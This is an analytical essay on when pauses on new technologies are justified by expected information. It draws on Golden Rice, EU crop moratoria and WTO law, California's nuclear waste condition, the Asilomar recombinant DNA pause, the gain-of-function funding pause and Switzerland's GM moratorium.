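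Slow breeding cannot explain the delay since April 2024, because regulators had already approved the rice for growing when the court revoked the permit. But the cost of that delay is uncertain. Wesseler and Zilberman quote an older estimate that Golden Rice would bring the Philippines between $16 million and $88 million a year. Stone and Glover object that the underlying study contains almost no information about the country beyond a few outdated health statistics. Glover, Kim and Stone (2020), in *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory*, add that many families at risk do not grow rice, or are unlikely to choose the varieties that carry the trait. Children in those families would not have eaten the rice even with a permit. The cost of delay depends on how many children would have eaten it, and an estimate that assumes every child at risk would have is too high.

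### Sugar beet and one euro per household

In *Biodiversity versus transgenic sugar beet*, Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2004) asked how much irreversible harm people in Europe could accept from an engineered sugar beet before waiting became the better choice. The beet tolerated a herbicide, so farmers could kill weeds without killing the crop. Possible irreversible harms included the spread of its genes to other plants. The economists estimated that Europe's stop on new crop approvals was costing about €169 million a year in private benefits from this one crop.

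They concluded that the stop was nevertheless correct if households valued the possible irreversible costs at an average of €1 a year or more. The European Union had well over a hundred million households, so a euro each comes to a sum comparable with the benefits of immediate release. A loss too small for any household to notice could therefore outweigh a gain that was important to beet growers.

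This result is only a threshold. It does not show that the beet would have damaged anything, or that households would have paid a euro to prevent it. Asking them might not settle the matter, since many people would probably agree to pay one euro for almost any good cause. A follow-up, *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* (2005), estimated the maximum tolerable irreversible environmental cost at €50 to €212 a year per hectare of the beet, depending on the country, or 27 to 80 percent of the reversible benefits. It questioned whether the real cost would be that high. Although both papers use the same kind of reasoning, the 2004 result looks like a defence of the moratorium and the 2005 result more like a case against it.

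The reason for waiting in this case also differs from the one campaigners usually give. Much of the uncertainty in these calculations is about how much growers would gain, because nobody can predict prices, weather and farm policy. That uncertainty shrinks over time even if nobody studies the crop's ecological effects. Passing this economic test would therefore not show that anybody was learning whether the crop was safe.

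### When different people gain and lose

All these calculations add up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. In the worked example, the possible gain of 100 could go entirely to the technology's users and the possible loss of 200 entirely to their neighbours.

| | Users | Neighbours | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 80 | −40 | 40 |
| Pause that reveals the truth | 72 | 0 | 72 |
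| Pause that reveals nothing | 72 | −36 | 36 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The users lose 8 from either pause, and the information is worth nothing to them because the harm it would prevent would fall on the neighbours. The neighbours prefer even a useless pause to going ahead, and a ban is as good for them as a perfect pause. The two groups could therefore disagree about policy even if they agreed on every probability. The informative pause has the best total across both groups, but that does not show that the users should give up 8 for their neighbours' sake, or that the neighbours should have to bear any risk at all. Economists often ask whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but this helps the losers only if someone actually pays them.

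Delaying Golden Rice mostly harms young children and pregnant women who eat little besides rice. They have little ability to lobby, and Wesseler and Zilberman note that no group as powerful as the opposition was publicising the dangers of going without the rice. Opponents who can afford a varied diet lose nothing if the rice never becomes available, and may gain some reassurance about the environment.

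The value placed on a year of life also affects how much the children's losses count in the estimate. Health services in rich countries often pay tens of thousands of dollars for an extra year of healthy life. If Wesseler and Zilberman had used $25,000 instead of $500, the feared harm needed to justify India's delay would have been about $85 billion, fifty times as high, even though the delay's effect on the children's health would have been the same.

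The harms of going ahead may also fall on poor people who gain nothing. When the Philippine Supreme Court banned field trials of Bt eggplant in 2015, it stressed that most eggplant growers are poor, small-scale farmers, for whom genetic contamination could be disastrous and irreversible. (The court withdrew that decision in 2016 because the trials were already over.) A farmer who never wanted the new crop and never shared in its higher yields could find its genes in the next harvest and lose buyers who insist on unmodified food.

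MASIPAG, which also objects to the iron and zinc rice, expects modified crops to replace traditional seeds and require more fertiliser and pesticide, trapping smallholders in debt (Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026)). Its complaint that corporations would own the seed is less convincing for this rice, which PhilRice and IRRI developed. The worry about pesticides is also odd for Bt eggplant, which is designed to resist a pest. But the risk of debt is a real question about prices and contracts, which a nutrition study would not answer.

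Governments can reduce some of this unfairness without settling whether to wait. A government that pauses a vitamin-enriched crop could spend more on supplements for the children who would have eaten it, and one that approves a modified crop could make its developers pay farmers whose fields it contaminates. Either measure would shift some of the burden to the people who benefit from the decision, or to the public as a whole. Neither would compensate a child who has already died, or remove a gene that has spread through the traditional varieties.

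## How can one test whether a pause is tied to expected information?

People who lose out from a pause can reasonably ask what they get in return. If its defenders say they are waiting for information, seven questions will help test that claim. Suppose a government stops farmers from planting an engineered oilseed rape because its herbicide tolerance might spread to wild relatives. For each question, the table gives an answer that would support the pause and one that would count against it.

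| Question | Passing answer | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| What decision is put off? | Whether farmers may plant this crop | "The future of farming" |
| Which finding would lead to approval, and which to a ban? | Approve if fewer than 1 in 10,000 wild seedlings near test plots carry the gene; ban if more than 1 in 100 do | "We must be sure that it is safe" |
| Who will produce it, and with what money? | A named institute with a five-year grant | "Further research is needed" |
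| Does the pause leave that work free to go on? | Yes, licensed test plots stay legal | No, the stop covers test plots too |
| When is an answer likely? | After four growing seasons | "When the science is settled" |
| What is the default at expiry? | Planting becomes legal unless parliament votes to extend the stop | The law does not say |
| Who judges that the condition is met? | A named panel that must publish its reasons | Whichever minister is in office |

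The trials could easily produce a figure between the two thresholds, so the government should also say in advance what it would do in that case, such as allowing the crop only far from its wild relatives. It is easier to check whether a government is funding the research. Switzerland, for example, paid for a national research programme during its moratorium on modified crops.

A default that keeps the pause in place can also pass the test, as long as the law states it. But whichever side the default favors gains if the research is inconclusive, so neither side should control the research. If planting becomes legal by default, the seed company gains from trials too small to be conclusive, and if the pause continues, the crop's opponents gain from preventing the trials.

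A pause produces a usable answer only if someone pays for the work, the pause permits it, the researchers finish in time, and the judges recognise the result. If each of these four conditions independently has a 50 percent chance of being met, the chance of an answer is one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. That is too low to justify the pause in the earlier worked example, which required better than one in nine, or about 11 percent. At 60 percent each, the chance is about 13 percent, which is just enough.

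### When no result would matter

A legislature can repair most failures by adding a grant, a date or a panel, but not a failure on the second check, which asks what findings would lead to approval or a ban. Suppose the minister in charge of the oilseed rape would refuse it even if the trials found no spread. Farmers would then wait four years for a refusal that the minister could have given at the start, even if the institute did excellent work and the panel reported on time.

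The earlier formula for the value of waiting gives the same result. People who would refuse the technology whatever they learned always get a payoff of 0, so for them a pause is worth the same as a ban.

Advocates of a pause need to name both a result that would lead to approval of the technology and one that would lead to a ban. If they can name only a result that would lead to a ban, they have not shown that they would ever approve the technology. A bad result may simply prolong the pause if they have named only what would lead to approval, because they have not said what would count as failure. They should name both results before the research starts, because people easily find faults in a study whose result they dislike. The result required for approval must also be one that a study could provide, and no study could prove that there is no risk.

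Opponents of a pause should also say what would persuade them to wait. They might name evidence that the danger is greater than they think, or a credible plan to resolve the question soon. Some opponents would refuse to wait even a month for a conclusive answer about a serious danger. They may believe that people have a right to use the technology, which is an argument for permission on the merits, and they should not present it as a complaint about the quality of the research. Others doubt only that a particular pause would produce useful information, and a funded research programme could remove that doubt. People who want to go ahead and learn from experience should also say what experience would make them stop.

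New evidence may change a group's decision even if most members would ignore it. Only three members of the President's Council on Bioethics preferred a moratorium on research cloning, and the other fourteen were evenly split. Evidence that persuaded those three could have produced a ten-to-seven majority in either direction, even if no one else had changed their mind. The check should therefore focus on the people whose votes could decide the outcome. Some supporters may be impossible to persuade, but that does not show that the pause is a ban.

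### Provisional measures in trade law

Trade law has had a version of these checks since 1995. The SPS Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) covers national rules that protect people, animals and plants from diseases, pests and unsafe food. Under Article 2.2, in the text reproduced by the WTO (2021), governments must base such rules on scientific principles and may not maintain them "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.7 allows an exception for provisional measures, but a government must meet four requirements:

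1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available, including information from international organisations and from other countries' measures.
3. The government seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

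A government that meets the first two conditions may adopt a measure, but it may keep the measure only if it also seeks the missing information and reviews the measure within a reasonable period. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Japan on both of these last conditions. To keep out the codling moth, Japan required exporters to show separately for each variety of fruit that their treatment killed the insect. The Appellate Body found that Japan had not sought evidence on whether the variety made any difference. It also found that Japan had not reviewed the rule within a reasonable period, although the obligation to do so was only four years old. The length of a reasonable period depends partly on how hard the information is to get, and in this case it was fairly easy.

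These requirements roughly match the questions about who produces the evidence and when. But Article 5.7 does not require a government to name a result that would change its policy, so a government could collect evidence for years without committing itself. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, points out that a government may also adopt a legitimate provisional measure and then refuse to do the research. Striking down the measure would expose people to a risk that nobody understands any better, while leaving it in place would reward the refusal.

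The European Commission published guidelines for precautionary measures in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (February 2000). CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted* lists six. Measures should be proportional to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with similar measures already taken. They should be based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and be reviewed as new data arrive. They should also make it possible to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

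That last guideline is more demanding than the usual call for further research because it lets a government make a particular company responsible for the studies. The company has an interest in the result, so somebody else should judge it.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a measure should last as long as the data remain "incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive" and the risk is considered too high to impose on society, with no required end date. Data about almost any technology are incomplete in some respect, so in practice a measure's length depends mostly on how much risk the government considers too high. A government that never specifies that level can keep its measure indefinitely and still follow the guidelines.

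### Europe's undeclared moratorium on modified crops

When the Commission published these guidelines, Europe had already stopped approving new genetically modified crops. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing such products. They had enough votes in the Council to do so, and the Commission did not push the applications through.

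The three countries that complained to the WTO dated the moratorium from October 1998, several months earlier than the panel did (ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*). The Commission replied that it had never banned safe products, and pointed to more than 30 approved foods and feeds (CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* (2006)). But some of those approvals came as late as January 2006, and they do not show what happened to the applications that were waiting in the meantime.

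The SPS Agreement requires authorities to complete their approval procedures without "undue delay". In its 2006 report on the case, known as *EC–Biotech*, the panel found that neither inadequate existing legislation nor the need for caution while the science developed excused the European delay. If an authority could keep postponing its decisions in the name of caution, the duty to complete the procedure would have no force. The panel pointed out that Europe could still be cautious in the decision itself, by refusing a crop, approving it with conditions, or adopting a provisional measure if the evidence was insufficient. An applicant can challenge any of these decisions.

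The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* stresses that this did not make every moratorium illegal. The panel suggested that authorities might be justified in suspending all approvals while they assessed new evidence, if that evidence contradicted earlier findings and was relevant to all the products awaiting approval. Such a pause would pass the second check much more easily than a wait for new labelling rules, which could not show whether any particular crop was safe.

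Because the panel treated the moratorium as a procedural decision, it never tested the moratorium itself against Article 5.7. It also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. Its report quotes an earlier ruling that the principle is reflected in Article 5.7 but cannot by itself excuse measures that break the agreement's other rules.

The panel did apply Article 5.7 to nine bans that six European governments had imposed on crops already approved by the EU, and had defended as provisional measures. According to the WTO's summary of the case, the bans failed under both Article 5.7 and Article 5.1, which requires governments to base their measures on a risk assessment. Under Article 5.1, the documents the governments relied on were not risk assessments that could support the bans. Under Article 5.7, the EU's own scientific committees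 had assessed the crops before approval, then examined the evidence the governments submitted and found no reason to change their conclusions. The panel therefore held that there was enough evidence for a risk assessment, so the bans did not meet the article's first requirement.

The panel's reading of Article 5.7 is stricter in one respect than the economic case for waiting. On that reading, a government could not use the article to wait for better evidence if the existing evidence was sufficient for a risk assessment. In the worked example, people already have a risk assessment, but waiting for a reliable answer is still better than going ahead. In a 2008 dispute over hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body was somewhat more flexible and accepted that new studies can make previously sufficient evidence insufficient.

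The moratorium may also have reduced learning in other countries. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the United States told the panel that the moratorium had contributed to decisions by some developing countries to restrict trade in modified products and impede research on them. This was one side's accusation in a dispute, but it is a reason to ask whether a pause leaves research free abroad as well as at home.

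The labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004, and the Commission approved a modified sweet corn the next month. During the moratorium, the European side had been waiting for legislation that it had to write itself. The moratorium might have passed more of the checks if governments had openly adopted it until that legislation was in place and set a deadline, although the panel would probably still have found undue delay.

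### California's wait for a place to put nuclear waste

California's legislature declared its moratorium on nuclear power openly and specified exactly what would end it. In 1976, the state barred new plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Used reactor fuel remains radioactive for thousands of years, and nuclear plants in the 1970s were keeping it in pools designed for short-term storage.

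*California § 25524.2* (Counsel Stack) requires the state's Energy Commission to find that a technology for permanent disposal exists, has been demonstrated, and has the approval of the responsible federal agency. It does not require a working disposal site. After the commission reports its finding, either house of the legislature has 100 legislative days to reject it by majority vote. A house that rejects it must give reasons and, where possible, tell the commission what to correct. If the commission reconsiders and reaches the same conclusion, the legislature can block the finding only by passing a statute through both houses.

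Several of the seven questions have unusually clear answers here: what decision the state is putting off, what would lead to approval and who judges. But no finding would lead to a permanent ban, so if disposal turned out to be impossible, the moratorium would continue. The law also has no end date. Most importantly, California cannot produce the answer itself, because disposing of this waste is a federal responsibility.

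The utilities Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison challenged the law and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court (*Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development*, 1983). The court said that a state moratorium based on safety would be invalid, because the federal government has exclusive authority over nuclear safety. California argued that its concern was economic. Without permanent disposal, storage space might run out, which could bring unpredictable costs or force reactors to close, and nobody could estimate the cost of disposal until the federal government had chosen a method. The court accepted this explanation and declined to investigate the state's "true motive".

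The ruling makes the second check harder to apply. The legislature had passed the law as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot initiative that set a similar condition and cited harm to the state's land and people. Voters rejected the initiative. Legislators who feared a reactor accident had a good legal reason to talk about storage costs instead, and an approved disposal method would not have removed their fear. Justices Blackmun and Stevens would have let a state refuse nuclear plants on safety grounds too, and legislators could then have been more open about what they were waiting for.

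Even if the concern was purely economic, the condition for ending the moratorium covers only part of the relevant evidence. Diablo Canyon, California's last operating nuclear plant, has run since the mid-1980s without a permanent disposal site for its spent fuel. Other plants in the state closed for reasons other than the lack of a site. San Onofre went offline for repairs and never restarted, and Rancho Seco shut after a referendum. These cases are evidence about the risk of forced closures that the state described in court, but they do not count towards ending the moratorium. Opponents of nuclear power can fairly reply that the full cost of guarding and eventually moving the fuel is still unknown.

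The federal government was supposed to start accepting used fuel by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the disposal site, but the project ran into technical, legal and managerial problems. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), the Energy Commission has never made the finding that would end the moratorium. In June 2026, two California representatives were still complaining that Congress was avoiding the question of permanent disposal (E&E News' *California Dems push Congress on nuclear waste* (2026)).

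Someone who in 1976 expected a one in twenty chance of success each year would have put the chance of fifty years without success at about 8 percent. After that long, they should suspect that the real yearly chance is much lower. Haakon Williams, who runs the campaign group Committee to Bridge the Gap, also thinks that a solution is no closer, but sees this as a reason to keep the moratorium (Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*). His position is coherent if it rests on the principle that nobody should create more waste without a permanent place to put it. That principle does not require predicting when a solution will come, but it supports a conditional ban rather than the value of waiting.

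In early 2026, state assemblymember Lisa Calderon tried to loosen the law with a bill that would have let the state approve new reactor types federally licensed since 2005 (Bloomberg Government, *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch*, 2026). The bill would have exempted those designs without answering the question about waste. By May, lawmakers had reduced it to a study (ExchangeMonitor, *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban*, 2026). The governor announced on September 30 that he had signed it (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry*, 2026), and the moratorium remains in force.

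Unlike the moratorium, the study has a deadline and an agency responsible for producing the information. The Energy Commission must assess whether new nuclear plants could help the state reach its goal of 100 percent zero-carbon electricity by 2045. One version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 2647*, gave it until January 1, 2028. The version that the Senate committee analysed also allowed state agencies to evaluate nuclear power despite the ban on building it. Calderon said agencies needed this permission because the moratorium had led them to leave nuclear power out of their 2021 modelling. If so, the moratorium discouraged the state from calculating what the state gave up by not building nuclear plants, even though the law never prohibited research. But no result would end the moratorium automatically, and the legislature has not said which result would persuade it to change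 the law.

How much California loses by continuing to wait is also disputed. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an earlier agreement to close Diablo Canyon, told Insurance Journal (2026) that no Californian utility had "the slightest interest" in building more nuclear plants. If he is right, the state currently loses little by keeping the moratorium. In the earlier lawsuit, however, a trial court found that the utilities would revive their plans if it struck down the restrictions. Utilities may show little interest today because nuclear power is expensive, or because they see no point in planning plants the state would not let them build.

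### Setting a date for something unpredictable

The end date of a pause can reflect how long it is worth waiting for a discovery, which people can estimate from the stakes and their chances of success. This answers the objection to these checks that any end date is arbitrary because nobody can schedule a discovery.

Suppose there is an even chance that a research programme can answer the question at all. If it can, it has a 30 percent chance of succeeding each year. The chance of an answer in the first year is 15 percent. If none comes, people should become less confident that the programme can succeed, and the chance falls to about 12 percent for the second year and 10 percent for the third. If each period in the worked example is a year, the pause should last at most two years under the one-in-nine threshold, or about 11 percent. With the larger possible loss of 300, which lowered the threshold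 to one in 27, it could last up to six years.

These numbers are invented, and real estimates would be rough, but even rough estimates are a better basis for a date than choosing five or ten years because the number is round. Researchers can also often schedule the work, even if they can't schedule a discovery. The oilseed rape trials need four growing seasons, so a review after three would be pointless. If bad weather ruins one season, a single extension for that stated reason would be reasonable.

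The objection is stronger when people would refuse the technology on present evidence. By their own estimate, they lose nothing by waiting another year, so they have no reason to set a date on which it goes ahead by default. Tying the measure to the state of the science, as the Commission does, suits them better. They should still set review dates, because otherwise new evidence could change the estimate without anyone having to act on it.

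### Declaring success too early

The opposite worry is that interested parties will exploit a precise exit condition. A company might design its trials to meet the threshold and avoid testing the cases most likely to go wrong, or it might lobby politicians to announce that the condition has been met.

Something like this nearly happened to California's law. While Congress was working on the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Senator James McClure proposed an amendment declaring that the act itself satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology and facilities. The Senate adopted it without debate. The House version left it out, which its manager said was to avoid overriding state law. Had the amendment survived, Congress would have declared the problem solved more than forty years ago, though there is still no permanent disposal site. More recently, Nucleation Capital,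 which invests in nuclear power, petitioned the state to treat the original concerns as satisfied, partly on the grounds that permanent storage makes less economic sense now that used fuel could be a valuable resource. That argument may be a good reason to change the law, but it does not show that anyone has met the law's condition.

A vague condition gives no better protection, because anyone can announce that a technology is "safe enough" and nobody can prove them wrong. McClure needed an act of Congress because the Californian condition was specific enough for people to see that it had not been met. A better safeguard is to separate the people who produce the evidence from those who judge it, and to require more than one body to agree.

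However, requiring more judges to agree also makes them more likely to reject a genuine success. Suppose each judge would accept a genuine success 90 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time. Three independent judges who must all agree will accept a false success less than 1 percent of the time, but will reject a genuine one 27 percent of the time. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a step that nobody can undo. For a product that a regulator can quickly withdraw, one competent judge is probably enough. California requires a federal approval and a state finding, and gives the legislature a chance to object. These requirements protect well against a premature announcement, but in fifty years the Energy Commission has never sent the legislature a finding.

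## Did past pauses end when their questions were answered?

California is still waiting after fifty years, but some other pauses have ended. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to stop some of their experiments with recombinant DNA, and seven months later they decided to resume most of them. The US government stopped funding certain research on dangerous viruses in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017. In Switzerland, voters halted the growing of genetically modified crops in 2005, and the government commissioned research into their risks and benefits. The researchers reported in 2012, but the moratorium is still in force.

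Supporters defended each of these three pauses partly as a way to learn more, and each time someone was responsible for investigating. But none of the pauses has ended because a study settled how dangerous the technology was.

### Recombinant DNA: back to work before the data

By the early 1970s biologists could cut pieces of DNA from different organisms, join them, and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Some had already put frog and fruit-fly DNA into *E. coli*, and several groups planned to use DNA from viruses and other animals. *E. coli* was a convenient host but a worrying one, because some strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

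In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Scientists could still work with other animal DNA, but Berg and his colleagues wanted them to think carefully before starting.

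The letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 with eleven signatures. Some signatories, such as Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped develop the technique and were postponing work in their own field. David Baltimore, who chaired the summit on heritable genome editing four decades later, also signed. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

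The signatories admitted that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly any experimental data existed. They wanted the pause to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to consider setting up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

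The most direct way to find out whether bacteria carrying tumour-virus DNA can infect an animal is to make such bacteria and give them to animals, but the signatories had just asked everyone not to make them.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, before the questions behind the pause had been answered. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) lists many unknowns. Scientists knew little about whether laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and even less about whether recombinant DNA helps or hinders their survival. They knew nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect animals or people. The participants nevertheless agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

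| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, safety cabinets, no sucking up liquids by mouth |
| Moderate | DNA from warm-blooded animals or animal viruses | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, host bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
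| High | Organisms that could do severe harm if they escaped | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

Containment made the missing answer less important. In the earlier worked example, people should refuse the technology if the chance of danger is above one in three. If containment prevents 99 percent of the loss, the average loss from a dangerous technology falls from 200 to 2, and people should go ahead unless the chance of danger is above about 98 percent. Almost no realistic study of the hazard would change their decision, so there is little reason to wait for one.

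The argument depends on containment working, which is also uncertain but much easier to test. A researcher can measure how fast a weakened strain dies outside the laboratory without knowing what harm it would do if it survived. Berg and colleagues therefore told investigators to test such strains rigorously before relying on them.

Some of the safeguards did not yet exist in February 1975. Researchers at the meeting realised that they could breed special bacteria that barely multiply outside the laboratory, and they expected to have them soon. Until then, many moderate-risk experiments had to wait. The participants also kept some experiments on hold regardless of the precautions then available. These included experiments with DNA from highly dangerous organisms or with toxin genes, and large-scale cultures that could make harmful products. The pause therefore ended in stages and continued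 for the riskiest work.

In June 1976, NIH issued detailed guidelines based on the approach for the researchers it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and separate grades for how thoroughly the host bacteria had to be weakened. They also prohibited some experiments. In the sixteen months between the conference and the guidelines, scientists had only the conference statement and any national codes to guide them.

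Much of the evidence on risk came later. In 1979 a team that included Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH published tests with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. They had put its DNA into *E. coli*, one of the experiments that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not catch the virus. With a different carrier, some mice became infected after an injection, though far less readily than from the virus itself. NIH relaxed its guidelines in several steps from 1979, as it accumulated more evidence of this kind and years of uneventful laboratory work went by.

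The Asilomar participants planned for protection to be strictest at the start and to change as methods improved and estimates of risk were revised up or down. After seven months, the moratorium gave way to something close to the adaptive cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. Most of the people who made that decision were scientists with an interest in resuming the research, which is a fair reason for suspicion. But they also agreed to precautions that took time and money and were stricter than later evidence showed to be necessary.

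### Gain-of-function research: a pause that waited for a policy

Broadly, gain-of-function research means changing a biological agent so that it acquires a new or stronger activity. The dispute concerns a small part of this research, in which scientists make a virus more harmful or better at spreading to study how a pandemic might begin. In 2011, two teams disclosed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu. In 2014, a series of safety incidents at federal laboratories led the government to reassess such work, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014).

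On 17 October 2014, the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services announced a pause on new federal funding for projects intended to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. They asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause exempted tests on naturally occurring viruses unless there was "a reasonable expectation" that the tests would make a virus more dangerous (quoted in Labroots' *Studies on Potential Pandemic Pathogens Put on Pause*). Agencies could also make exceptions for urgently needed work. Francis Collins of NIH later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had let ten of them continue.

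Estimates of the danger differed enormously. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Tom Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. They based this on the rate of accidental infections in American high-security laboratories. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the two H5N1 teams, replied that general accident rates did not apply to his laboratory, which had extra safeguards. He calculated that an infection would spread out of it less than once in 33 billion years.

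The benefits were also in dispute. HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) says this research helps scientists assess which viruses might cause a pandemic and develop countermeasures. Critics doubted that it provided much that safer methods could not. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, met a few days after the announcement. Its minutes, NSABB (2014), mention the Ebola epidemic in West Africa as a reminder of why scientists need to study dangerous pathogens.

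The pause would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, so no finding about these questions could end it by itself. The government would first assess the risks and benefits, with recommendations from the advisory board and public meetings organised by the National Research Council. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish in 2015.

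NIH commissioned the assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which delivered its final report of more than 1,000 pages in April 2016. Gryphon found too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes to calculate the absolute chance of a pandemic with confidence. It therefore mostly compared the altered viruses with the natural ones that laboratories already handle. Only some kinds of alteration added much to the risk. Gryphon assessed the benefits largely in words, so readers could not simply subtract the risks from the benefits.

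Estimates of how much an experiment would increase the existing risk were useful for deciding which projects needed the most attention. They did little to settle the argument between Lipsitch and Fouchier. Two people can agree that an experiment makes the risk ten times larger and still disagree about whether to go ahead, if one thinks the existing risk is negligible and the other thinks it is already too high.

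The missing data could also have been collected during the pause. People doing ordinary laboratory work drop tubes, tear gloves and fail to notice infections too, so researchers could have measured how often these mistakes happen without altering a virus. A programme to record and study them could have started in 2014 and produced results before the pause ended.

In May 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies was risky enough to need extra oversight, and that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits would not justify their risks. The White House issued guidance based on this advice in January 2017, shortly before a change of president. HHS adopted its own framework on 19 December, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. Under the framework, department experts would review certain proposals before funding and consider, among other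 things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

The pause lasted 38 months, instead of the expected 14 or so. For the last 19, the assessment and the advice were complete, and researchers were waiting for officials to write and adopt a policy. The policy met the exit condition in the sense that it gave the government a way to decide. But it left each decision to a panel of reviewers, who still had no agreed estimate of the chance of a pandemic.

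The disagreements soon returned as arguments over which projects the framework should cover. Only a handful of projects went to review in its first years, and in early 2023 the advisory board recommended a broader definition. The White House published a wider policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it took effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. This second pause was broader than the first, since it could apply to any infectious agent or toxin. NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer.

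The order gave officials 120 days to produce the new policy, and the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. Anyone defending the second pause as a wait for information would have to explain what officials expected to learn in those four months that they had not learned in the three years of the first pause. The second pause is easier to defend as a precaution while officials wrote stricter rules, but that defense depends heavily on how soon they finished.

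### Switzerland: five years that became twenty-five

On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters approved a popular initiative that barred farmers for five years from planting genetically modified crops or keeping genetically modified animals for food. Research remained legal, including field trials. The Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2005* (2006) gives the official result as 1,125,835 votes to 896,482, with a majority in every canton.

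The Swiss government, the Federal Council, had opposed the initiative. No one was growing modified crops in Switzerland, and a law in force since 2004 already required a long and strict approval procedure. The initiative's supporters included the Greens, environmental and consumer groups and the national farmers' union. According to the Federal Council's later *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2009), they mainly wanted to market Swiss produce as free of genetic engineering and to respect the public's dislike of modified food. They also wanted time to gather scientific knowledge and to write rules that would protect conventional farms.

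Voters had a similar mixture of reasons. Hirter and Linder (2005), in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005*, surveyed people after the vote and let them give more than one reason. Among those who had voted yes, 76 percent mentioned opposition to gene technology, ranging from distrust to rejection on principle, and 55 percent said the technology was still too uncertain. The figures for first reasons alone were 41 and 25 percent.

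That 25 percent made up about 14 percent of everyone who voted, and the initiative won with 55.7 percent. If half of them had voted no because research had already reassured them, it would have lost with just under 49 percent. So new evidence could in principle have changed the result, even though most supporters of the moratorium objected to the technology itself. One reason not to read too much into these numbers is that 68 percent of voters in the survey thought the initiative would prohibit gene technology in general.

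Five days after the vote, the government launched a national research programme, NRP 59 (NFP 59 in German), with 12 million francs for 30 projects. The researchers were to find out whether modified crops could harm the environment, whether they would be useful to Swiss farmers, and whether they could coexist with other crops on the country's small farms. They studied plants including wheat, maize and strawberries. Dieter Imboden, who headed the research council responsible, was sceptical from the start. According to Hänggi's *Die Wissenschaft hat gesprochen* (2012), he said that such programmes lead people to expect science to decide a polarised question.

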